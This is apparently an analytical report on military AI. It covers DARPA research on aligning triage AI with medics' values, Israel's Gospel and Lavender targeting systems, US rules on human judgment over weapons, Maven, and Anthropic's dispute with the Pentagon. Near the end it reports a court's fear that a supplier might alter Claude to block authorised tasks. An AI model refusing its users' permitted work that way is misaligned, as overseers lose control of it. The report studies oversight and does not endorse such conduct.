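An alignment score measures how closely a system's decisions match a person's. The crudest version gives 1 for the same choice and 0 for the opposite one. Cohn and colleagues instead compare the two spreads of decisions, using a measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

P is the medic's distribution of choices, Q is the system's, and M is the average of the two. H is entropy, which increases as the choices are spread more evenly. If entropy is measured in bits, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap, so a low divergence means high alignment.

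Suppose, in the same invented example, that Jones treats the blameless casualty first in eight of ten similar cases. A system that does so in seven has a divergence from Jones of about 0.01, and one that does so in two has a divergence of about 0.28. Because the measure compares overall patterns, two decision-makers could score as well aligned and still disagree about particular patients.

### Whom the medics trusted

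The researchers then show the medic the decisions of several unnamed decision-makers and ask how much the medic trusts each one and which one they would let decide. In the studies by Cohn and colleagues, participants did not learn whether a decision-maker was a person or an AI. DARPA originally planned to include a human triage professional for comparison.

At first, alignment did not significantly predict trust among 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics. Cohn and colleagues then shortened the scenarios and added scores for the severity of each injury, to make the trade-offs clearer. This time alignment predicted trust and delegation for the attribute about saving lives, but not for the one about quality of life. When they recalculated the results with a new measure of the attributes, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both.

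The new scoring may well be better, since it compares each person's answers with a larger group's instead of relying on experts to rate every option. But trying a second method after the first fails gives researchers another chance to find a relationship by luck, so the recalculated result needed a new test.

McVay and colleagues ran a larger test using their four attributes. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, 52 of them combat medics, and analysed the answers of 64. Each participant saw decisions by an AI steered close to their own profile, an AI steered far from it, and a baseline AI with no target profile.

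Trust rose with alignment, with a correlation of .22 when the systems matched a single attribute and .23 when they matched several at once. Alignment also predicted whether participants would rather delegate to the aligned system than to the baseline. Each additional unit of alignment multiplied the odds of choosing the aligned system by 2.75, which would raise an even chance to about 73 percent.

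Participants preferred the aligned system to the baseline in 85 percent of the forced choices, which matches the goal Kitware gives for the second phase, up from 60 percent. But participants had to choose one of the two AI systems and could not say they would delegate to neither, so the result does not show whether medics would hand over their patients to an AI at all.

The programme's researchers have also published related work in conference proceedings and journals. Summerville, Marti and colleagues presented *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* in May 2025, and *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* appeared in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* that October. Summerville is also one of McVay's co-authors, so her paper is not an independent replication. Chen and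 colleagues are independent, but they tested whether models can follow a profile, not whether medics trust the result.

### How a weak correlation can produce a large majority

The correlation between alignment and trust is weak, at .23. Its square is about .05, so alignment accounts for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. Yet the same participants chose the aligned system 85 percent of the time.

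Suppose four medics rate their trust in an aligned system at 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each rates the baseline half a point lower. All four would choose the aligned system, but the correlation between alignment and trust across the eight ratings is only .22, because trust varies much more between medics than between the two systems. The most trusting medic's rating of the baseline, 4.5, is well above the 2 that the most sceptical medic gives the aligned system.

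A forced choice removes these differences because each person compares both systems. It also counts a slight preference as much as a strong one, so the 85 percent shows that the preference was consistent, but it could have been small. An army that wants medics to step back and let the system work needs to know how much they trust it, and the weak correlation is more informative about that.

### The British trial

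In October 2025 the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran its own trials with DARPA's tools at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, participants first answered desktop scenarios that measured their priorities, then dealt with a simulated mass-casualty event in virtual reality. Afterwards they reviewed the decisions of a "lead medic" and said whether they would trust this medic enough to delegate to them. Participants learned only after the exercise that the lead medic was an AI, either aligned or misaligned with their priorities.

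Soldiers of 16 Medical Regiment, which supports Britain's airborne forces, took part in the trials, according to ParaData. Dstl announced the trials in March 2026 without giving results, and the analysis was still under way when UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* covered them in April.

Hiding the AI is a good way to study alignment. If participants had known, some might have rejected every decision because a machine made it, and others might have been impressed by the technology. But because the medics believed the decision-maker was human, the trial measures whether they would delegate to a colleague who thinks as they do. It does not show what it would take for them to delegate to an AI, which is what Dstl wants to know.

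Whether the decision-maker is a human or a machine could matter a great deal. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya et al., 2025) cites research by Bigman and Gray in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions in medicine and the military. It also cites work by Candrian and Scherer that found people more willing to delegate to an AI, partly because a machine has no selfish motives. The West Point cadets followed human and AI advisers about equally often, but they were identifying aircraft, not treating patients. These findings therefore provide no standard penalty to subtract from the British figures, when they appear, to account for the decision-maker being a machine. In a follow-up study, researchers could tell half of the participants beforehand that the decision-maker is a machine and compare the two groups.

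### Agreement is not correctness

Cohn and colleagues treat the alignment score as a measure of an AI's trustworthiness. This confuses whether people trust a system with whether it deserves their trust. A medic who habitually overlooks internal bleeding may trust an AI with the same habit because it agrees with them, even though it misses the same injuries.

Smith and colleagues inadvertently provide evidence for this worry. They gave triage scenarios to 263 civilians with no medical training, then showed them a simulated decision-maker's choices in similar cases. When the decision-maker had made the same choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. The correlations between agreement and trust were .15 and .22 in the two groups of participants, close to the medics' figures. These civilians had no medical expertise, so their trust can't have reflected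 good medical judgment. The medics did have expertise, but their similar result may come from the same ordinary tendency to like people who agree with us.

DARPA modelled the programme on medical imaging, where radiologists often disagree about the exact edge of an organ or tumour. Researchers compare an algorithm's outline with the range of outlines that experts draw, and accept it if it falls within that range. This works because the experts are all tracing the same object, so their range probably contains the truth. Triage differs because medics who rank patients by blame and medics who don't are not estimating the same fact. The early plan was also to compare an algorithm with a range of trusted experts. A system tuned to one medic may instead reproduce that medic's oddities.

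Aligning an AI closely with the medic also takes away the benefit of a second opinion. An AI that thinks differently from the medic will sometimes be annoying and wrong, but it might notice a patient the medic has written off. A closely aligned AI is more likely to miss the same patient, and the medic is less likely to check its work.

Explanations might help, since a medic who sees that a system prioritized a patient on the basis of unit loyalty can object. Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations had the most effect on people who already agreed with the decision, but in their estimates, the absence of explanations lowered trust more among people who disagreed. Neither this difference nor the overall effect of explanations was statistically significant, so the experiment does not settle whether explanations help or whom they affect most.

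### What the law allows

Some of these attributes conflict with the law of armed conflict. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 requires armed forces to care for wounded and sick soldiers on either side without discrimination by nationality, race, religion or similar criteria, and only urgent medical reasons may determine the order of treatment. The International Committee of the Red Cross states that "only medical reasons and not nationality authorize priority in treatment." A rule of customary law, quoted as rule 110 in Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Wounded and Sick Persons*, also forbids any distinction among the wounded except on medical grounds.

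Affiliation focus and merit focus are both non-medical distinctions by definition. In the British trial, merit focus meant whether a medic would treat an injured attacker or a victim first. That is close to the situation the Convention exists to address, because a wounded enemy who has stopped fighting has the same claim to care as the soldier he shot. The same rule would apply to an unmanned evacuation vehicle that chose which casualties to load first.

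When two patients need help equally urgently, medical reasons can't settle who goes first, but a medic can start with the nearest casualty or choose at random. Neither method ranks patients by who they are, so loyalty isn't needed even as a tie-breaker. The programme's defenders could reply that attributes such as affiliation matter only in such ties, since Dstl says its question about affiliation assumed comparable injuries. But injuries are rarely identical in practice, and a system with a strong preference for its own unit has many opportunities to treat a slightly less urgent case as "comparable".

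The other attributes are easier to defend. Trying to save the most lives is a reason to prioritize some patients on medical grounds, although it can conflict with treating the most urgent case first. The choice between searching for more casualties and staying with the present ones is about how to use scarce time, and a medic's concern for personal safety need not depend on who the patient is. Expected quality of life is harder to classify because, although it depends on a medical prognosis, a medic who gives low priority to people likely to have severe impairments may be discriminating by disability.

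Measuring an unlawful tendency is itself lawful, and it could be useful because an army that found a strong affiliation focus among its medics could correct it in training. The programme has also had legal and ethical advisers from the University of Maryland and the Institute for Defense Analyses since it began. But if the software copied every attribute it measured, it could apply one medic's bias to thousands of patients.

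### The case for adjustable values

The best argument for In the Moment is that a triage system will have values whether or not anyone chooses them. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Falcon 7B chose the "high" answers about 61 percent of the time without being instructed or designed to. An army that refuses to set a system's priorities will get whatever priorities the system's training produced. Measuring those priorities at least makes them visible, and Adams and colleagues' method lets an inspector see how the system scored each option.

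One fixed setting would also fit some missions badly. Turek argues that "one-size-fits-all risk values" won't work because combat changes fast and a commander's intent differs between scenarios. A medic with one casualty and a helicopter on the way can reasonably take different risks from one with forty casualties and no transport. *From Talk to Triage* argues more broadly that developers should stop looking for one universal set of values and build systems that people can align with a particular domain, task and user. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) similarly says that a system should reflect human values and priorities as well as make accurate recommendations.

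Matching the AI's decisions to the medic's priorities also has a moral advantage when the medic remains responsible for the result. People who delegate a decision usually want it made much as they would make it. If the AI acts on the medic's priorities, the medic can defend the decision honestly afterwards, and it seems fairer to hold them responsible for it than for a choice they would never have made.

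Designers could fix affiliation and merit at zero for all users and put medical urgency first, then let medics or commanders adjust how the system weighs the remaining trade-offs, such as how long to search for more casualties. That would keep most of the flexibility Turek wants. It would also lower the alignment score for any medic who favours their own unit. Based on the programme's own findings, that medic would probably trust the system a little less, but an army should accept that loss of trust.

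An army would also have to decide whose profile the AI should use. The experiments match the AI to the medic who judges it, but Dstl imagines the principles of "an experienced medic" guiding other practitioners. Those practitioners will not all share that medic's priorities, and the ones who differ most are likely to trust the system least, even though they may need it most if they are inexperienced. To persuade them, the army would need evidence that patients do better when the system decides, which an alignment score cannot provide.

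## AI-generated targets and human approval in the Israeli military

During the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used software to help find targets and required people to approve them. One tool, the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), points intelligence analysts to buildings and other objects, while another, Lavender, covers people. Ben Daniel reports in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that by 10 November 2023 the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. That is about 430 a day, roughly three times the 2014 rate, although the total does not show how many targets came from software.

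The West Point cadets and the medics in DARPA's programme judged invented cases, whereas Israeli officers in Gaza approved strikes on real people. The military and its critics disagree about how much thought the officers gave each approval.

### What the two systems do

The IDF (2024) acknowledges both tools in an account it last updated in October 2026. The Gospel, which it first used in operations in 2021, combines large datasets and suggests objects that may have links to an armed group. An analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. The IDF describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and says that being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target.

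The demand for faster targeting predates this war. In earlier conflicts, the Israeli air force hit every target it knew of within a few weeks, according to Noah Sylvia, an analyst at RUSI, a British defence institute. In 2019 Israel therefore announced a targeting directorate, in which hundreds of soldiers and analysts build a bank of targets before a war starts. Sylvia doubts media reports that the Gospel produces finished targets with casualty estimates. Sylvia thinks it more likely that software finds patterns in the data and people create the targets, which is close to the IDF's description.

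Anonymous testimony about Lavender contradicts that description. Three people familiar with the systems told the Washington Post that Lavender, which the military developed in 2020, scores how likely each person is to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, two armed groups in Gaza. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of that reporting, factors that could raise a score include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, frequently changing address or phone number, and appearing in Hamas files.

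The most detailed account is an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who spoke to six intelligence officers. Wolf (2025) uses the procedure they described as an example in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, without assuming that the report is accurate. The officers said that a program called Lavender rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and proposed anyone above a set threshold as a target. A person then checked only that the target was male, since the armed groups had no known female operatives. A second program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted operators when the man got home, and an attack followed.

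Abraham and Rachel Szor later made *NAZA* (2026), a documentary named after the Hebrew military shorthand for collateral damage. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that the film draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel and on earlier investigative reporting. The film is therefore not fully independent confirmation of the 2024 article.

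The table lists the main anonymous claims beside the military's replies. The replies come from the IDF's published account, an April 2024 statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, and a rebuttal of the film reported by Ben Kimon (2026) in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*.

| Claim | Who made it | Military's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender scores how likely a person is to be a militant | Officers who spoke to +972, and three people who spoke to the Washington Post | The IDF uses no AI that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist |
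| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Officers who spoke to +972 | Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each target | One officer who spoke to +972 | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| About 10 percent of those marked were the wrong people | +972 | The IDF regularly updates Lavender and verifies its data |
| A strike could put 20 civilians at risk to kill a junior operative, or 200 to kill a senior commander | A person in *NAZA* | Binding directives never gave automatic approval for a fixed number of civilians |

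The scoring claim has the best support, because two news organisations reported it from people who knew the system. The figure of 20 seconds has weaker support. Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel’s Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) quotes a passage in which one officer describes it as a personal habit early in the war. Fortune (2024) reports that other officers also described checks lasting seconds, but says it could not verify any of these accounts.

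Several of the military's replies describe what its directives require, which doesn't establish what happened. The testimony is also inconclusive, because an officer may have seen only one unit or one stage of the process.

### What a quick check could catch

One person spending 20 seconds on each name could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five 40-hour weeks. If 10 percent of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people on the list were not militants. Confirming that a target is male would catch an error only if the person was a woman, so it would miss a man whom the software had confused with his cousin.

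The IDF responds that identifying a target is only the first step. Its spokespeople say that the film's interviewees worked in intelligence and mostly described early stages, whereas operational commanders approve strikes. Tal Mimran, a legal expert who has taken part in deliberations over strikes, told SIGNAL Media that after a system locates a target, a team of experts weighs the intelligence, the risks, the military benefit and the legality of an attack. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* points out that even the +972 article described bombing as "subject to an examination of collateral damage".

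Both accounts could therefore be partly true if a hasty check of the man's identity was followed by a more careful assessment of the strike. But that assessment would not correct a mistaken identity, because a lawyer who weighs civilian deaths against the value of killing a Hamas fighter has to assume that the man is one. According to the NZ Herald, reports to senior leaders did not indicate how the intelligence was derived. If so, a commander could not tell which identifications needed further checking.

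Outside experts have defended the process. The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting* quotes a report by retired American commanders, who concluded that the IDF had complied overall with the law of armed conflict. The IDF briefed them on its operations during a visit to Israel. Such a visit is better for learning how a procedure should work than for finding out how analysts applied it when they were busy.

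### Who set the limits on civilian harm

People decide how many civilian deaths to accept for a target, what score makes someone a suspect, and whether to attack suspects at home. These decisions can determine whether a strike happens, even when the software produces the same name. If intelligence places a junior operative at home with eight civilians, an army that accepts at most two civilian deaths for such a target calls off the strike, while an army that accepts twenty may go ahead. Experts quoted in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* likewise attribute the destruction in Gaza to human decisions.

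The Jerusalem Post's article on the film argues that the important dispute is over which limits the military set, how reliable its casualty estimates were, and what happened when a predicted toll came close to a limit. The military insists that no fixed number ever brought automatic approval. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* cites the newspaper's earlier reporting that the IDF has sometimes set a formula for acceptable civilian deaths per Hamas official, but never meant it to approve strikes automatically. That does not settle how officers used the numbers, since an officer with many targets to process can easily start treating a limit as permission for any strike below it.

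The same newspaper reports that the air force sometimes redirected missiles after launch because civilians had appeared. The IDF also told the newspaper that mistakes are more likely in operations such as the hostage rescue of June 2024, when people had even less time to understand the battlefield.

The software may still influence who is at risk. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) describes the Gospel as a tool that links a person of interest to a place that recurs in reports, and says that in Gaza this place would probably be the family home. Analysts who started from such suggestions would propose more strikes on homes, even if they followed every rule.

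### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires militaries to do "everything feasible" to verify targets. Wolf argues that this duty applies at every stage of using such a system, although discussion has focused on the person at the screen. An army first decides which class of people it may lawfully attack, such as active members of an armed group. It then chooses a method for sorting people into that class, and the features to sort them by, before it classifies and locates individuals.

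Verification at the earlier stages can prevent errors that no operator would notice. Frequent changes of address and phone number might distinguish militants from civilians in peacetime, but people who flee bombing also move often and lose their phones. An army could test whether this pattern still distinguishes militants and stop using it if it doesn't, without giving operators more time to review each target. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* finds no indication that the military had a process for correcting Lavender's model while it was in use.

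Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time to excuse a failure to take precautions. This seems right, because otherwise "feasible" precautions would be whatever an army's own schedule allowed. A brigade under rocket fire may have only seconds to decide, but a strike on a junior operative asleep at home is rarely that urgent.

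More thorough checks would have taken a manageable amount of staff time. A hundred analysts working twelve-hour days could spend an hour on each of 37,000 names in about a month. An hour is 180 times as long as 20 seconds, though it would be too short for difficult cases, and analysts would have to check again before a strike that came weeks later. Opinio Juris similarly suggests that the two tools could be a useful start if the IDF employed enough analysts to investigate each recommendation.

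### Two experiments with a replica system

Experiments with Israeli military personnel found the opposite of the automation bias that the wartime testimony seems to describe. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, reports two experiments with 2,015 participants. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI targeting system and asked participants to decide on simulated strikes. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the target intelligence came from either AI or human analysts, so that the researchers could compare how much participants deferred to each.

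In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes research he did with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially if the expected civilian harm was high. He reports no evidence of automation bias, but does not say how large the gap was. The sample was large enough that even a small difference could be statistically significant.

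More detailed information removed the gap. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the first experiment lacked this information, while the scenarios in the second included three pieces of source data. If so, differences between the two groups of participants may have contributed to the change, but the added information is the most likely cause.

Explanations thus seem to make people rely on AI about as much as on human analysts. The paper's abstract presents this as progress and describes participants' evaluations as more thoughtful, but whether it is progress depends on what the explanation contains. An analyst who can compare three intercepted messages with the originals may find a mistake. If the software shows only the three messages that support its conclusion and omits a fourth that contradicts it, the explanation makes a mistake more convincing.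 Approval rates can't distinguish these cases, because they don't show whether people approved the right strikes.

The finding of algorithm aversion is also relative, so an officer can trust software less than a colleague and still check the proposals of both far too little. If, hypothetically, officers approved 95 percent of strikes proposed by human analysts and 90 percent of identical strikes proposed by AI, they would show algorithm aversion while still approving most of the AI's proposals.

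### Why wary officers might approve targets quickly

The experiments measured how individuals decide in a research setting, without a quota to meet, a superior waiting for an answer or exhaustion from weeks of war. In Gaza, according to the +972 article, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone. An officer who doubted the software could still adopt its lists, because the army had already decided how far to trust it.

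People must also know that an algorithm was involved to be averse to it. Participants in the experiments knew where their information came from, but commanders whose reports did not indicate how the intelligence was derived would have had no reason to treat an AI-generated target differently from any other.

Emotion may also have mattered. According to the same comment under Schneier's post, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Such feelings were probably stronger in the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 than in a survey, and could have raised approvals whatever the source of the target.

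The experiments don't refute the testimony, since both could be accurate if individual caution has little effect on a procedure designed for speed. For the same reason, the testimony doesn't show that soldiers naturally defer to machines. Researchers could test this explanation by adding a time limit, a daily quota and a commander's endorsement of the software to the same replica. Wartime records of how long each approval took, and how often analysts rejected a suggestion, would be even better evidence.

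### When every approval is sound

Shereshevsky is more concerned about a danger that would remain even if every target were lawful and every approval careful. He and Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem argue that the law of armed conflict depends on armies showing restraint that it does not require. The law never obliges an army to attack every lawful target, and armies usually attack fewer than the law permits, for moral or practical reasons or because they lack the capacity to attack them all.

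Software can remove the limit on how many targets an army can identify. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If the army attacked all of them, each strike killed two civilians on average, and lawyers reasonably judged each strike proportionate, the human-led process would lead to 200 civilian deaths a year and the AI system to 36,500. The army need not have broken any rule, because proportionality weighs civilian harm against military advantage separately for each attack.

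Ben Daniel, a severe critic of the Israeli campaign, recounts an exchange about a shortage of targets two days into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reportedly told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. When Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. A month later, the number struck had reached 15,000. Ben Daniel concludes that AI gave Israel's leaders the means to kill on a scale they already wanted. By February 2026, Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths, though this total does not show how many people died in strikes that software helped to plan.

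In the same exchange, Netanyahu reportedly replied, "I don't care about targets", and demanded that the air force bring down buildings. One objection, then, is that a government with this attitude might have bombed just as heavily without the software, and with worse intelligence. Shereshevsky accepts that nobody yet knows whether armies in such wars would destroy much less without decision-support systems, and he presents the argument about restraint as theory rather than an empirical finding.

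As one remedy, he and Shany discuss a stricter proportionality rule for strikes planned with the help of software. The law could presume such a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or it could allow civilian harm only when the target is of high value. The difficulties, according to Shereshevsky, are that states would have to agree on what counts as high value, and that a defender might respond by placing more fighters and equipment among civilians, where the stricter rule would protect them.

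An army could also avoid the rule by denying that software assisted a strike, and the IDF already insists that Lavender is only a database. It might also treat a fixed threshold as an allowance, as critics say happened with the alleged limits of 20 and 200. A cap on the harm from each strike would not limit how many strikes take place. In the example above, halving the average toll to one civilian would still leave 18,250 dead. Restricting AI-assisted strikes to high-value targets would reduce the number of strikes more directly, since most of the people on a list of 37,000 cannot be senior commanders.

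## The American rule on human judgment, and limits set by AI suppliers

The Israeli military points to human approval as the safeguard on its targeting software. The United States has a written policy on how much humans must decide, but it covers weapons, not the software that advises on their use. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over any use of force.

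The directive doesn't require a person to approve every attack, and it doesn't ban any type of weapon.

### What the directive requires

A US government white paper from August 2018 calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A commander can exercise judgment without manually controlling the weapon, by deciding before launch how, when, where and why to use it and by determining that this use complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A brigade commander who sends a drone to search a valley and attack any rocket launcher it finds may therefore satisfy the directive, even though nobody approves the individual target.

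Other requirements concern testing and training. The weapon must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who takes countermeasures. If it cannot complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or ask for further instructions. Its displays must be easy for trained operators to understand, and the department must be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, testers must evaluate it again.

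Some weapons also need two rounds of approval from senior officials. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the under secretary for policy and the under secretary for research and engineering must approve the weapon before formal development. The vice chairman and the under secretary for policy must approve it again before it enters service, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. The deputy secretary can waive this review in case of "urgent military need", but the defence act for 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

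The review depends mainly on who selects the target:

| System | Who selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A homing missile that an officer fires at a particular launcher | The officer | No |
| A supervised gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles | The gun | No, because the directive exempts such defences |
| A drone that searches a valley and attacks any launcher | The drone | Yes, unless the deputy secretary waives it |
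| Software that recommends a launcher to an officer | The officer, on the software's advice | No, because the software is not a weapon |

### Why decision support largely escapes

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so most decision-support software falls outside it. Suppose a program flags a hundred vehicles as launchers, an officer accepts all of them within an hour, and missiles destroy them. The missiles count as semi-autonomous because a person selected their targets, and the program is not a weapon. Neither the missiles nor the program needs senior review, although together they may do most of what an autonomous weapon does. The law of armed conflict still applies to every strike, but the directive's rules on testing, displays and shutting down a malfunctioning system don't apply to the program.

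Specialists disagree about how much to change. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) proposes updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them. Horowitz and Kahn, who ran the West Point experiment, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is, rather than whether it is. A scale would suit modern drones better than a yes-or-no test. But to cover the hundred vehicles, the scale would also have to measure how much of the officer's choice the software had already made.

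### Maven and the war against Iran

The Maven Smart System is the best-known American example of such software. It combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors on one map, flags possible targets, and helps staff pass a chosen target to a unit that can strike it. American forces used it in the 2026 war against Iran.

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, reported in 2024 that about 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Such a small team may have little time for each target. If 2,000 people work a 12-hour shift on 1,000 targets, they have 24 staff hours for each one, while 20 people have about 14 minutes. The comparison comes from army exercises, so it doesn't show how carefully anyone checked targets in Iran.

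Much of the time saved was probably clerical, such as copying coordinates between computers or telephoning another headquarters, and software can do that work without harming anyone's judgment. But a commander who sees how fast the system runs may also cut the time spent checking whether the target is real. A staff that kept some of the saved time for checking could be faster and more careful than the staff of 2003.

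During the war, a strike hit a school in Minab, and by March 2026 Military Times was describing a deadly school strike in Iran as a shadow over the Pentagon's push for AI targeting. The strike is weak evidence against Maven unless someone can show what the software contributed. The software might have labeled the school as a military building, or a person might have entered the building in a target database years earlier and nobody checked whether its use had changed. In the second case, AI would not have caused the error, though a faster process could have made it harder to catch. Investigators can tell which happened only if they have records of the data the targeting staff used, the software's recommendations and who reviewed them.

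Oliverio reports that witnesses at the congressional hearing in September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. This criticism applies both to Maven and to the directive, under which an officer's approval is enough to make a missile semi-autonomous, whether the officer studied the target for an hour or for ten seconds. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

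In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia. He found that civilian harm increased when AI was introduced to targeting, and saw no evidence that the technology had reduced it. AI may not have caused the increase, because other conditions changed too. In March 2017, for instance, President Trump relaxed the limits on strikes in parts of Somalia. Still, the finding weakens the claim that AI targeting has already been shown to spare civilians.

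### What Congress might change

The directive is only a policy, which the department can rewrite. Congress has so far mostly required the department to keep it informed. The department must notify Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive and report each year through 2029 on autonomous weapons it has approved or deployed.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the annual defence bill goes further. It would write the existing review into law and specify what human judgment requires in practice, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, and return it to manual control. They would need adequate data to monitor it, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The department would also have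 to collect reports of failures and near misses.

Records of this kind would help after a strike like the one in Minab, if the final law required them for decision-support software. They would also make it harder for an army to misstate how it used its software. The draft assigns the department's operational testing office to check that systems work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, which could leave it without enough staff to do the testing.

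The draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of military AI and largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons. It drew mainly on a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the Republican majority accepted it into the committee's text. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that a provision from Senator Mark Kelly was meant to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force.

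These rules were still proposals in the autumn. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version the full House had passed with the Senate committee's draft. A week later, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged legislators to include strong limits.

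In June, meanwhile, Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In the autumn, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

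### The dispute with Anthropic

AI suppliers can also set limits through their terms of sale. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, tried to keep two such limits. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions. In January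 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Hegseth on 24 February. By the company's account, which the department does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would declare it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

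Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 28 February American warships were firing Tomahawk missiles in the operation against Iran, and the armed forces kept using Claude during the war. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. It cancelled its contracts with the company and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

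Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair process, and violated the procurement law at issue in that case. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. That ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

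Both courts considered whether the department could trust Anthropic not to interfere with its own product. The California court found that Anthropic has no access to a model once it is deployed in a national security system. The company cannot technically enforce its terms there or directly see how the department uses Claude. The appeals court's majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing authorised tasks.

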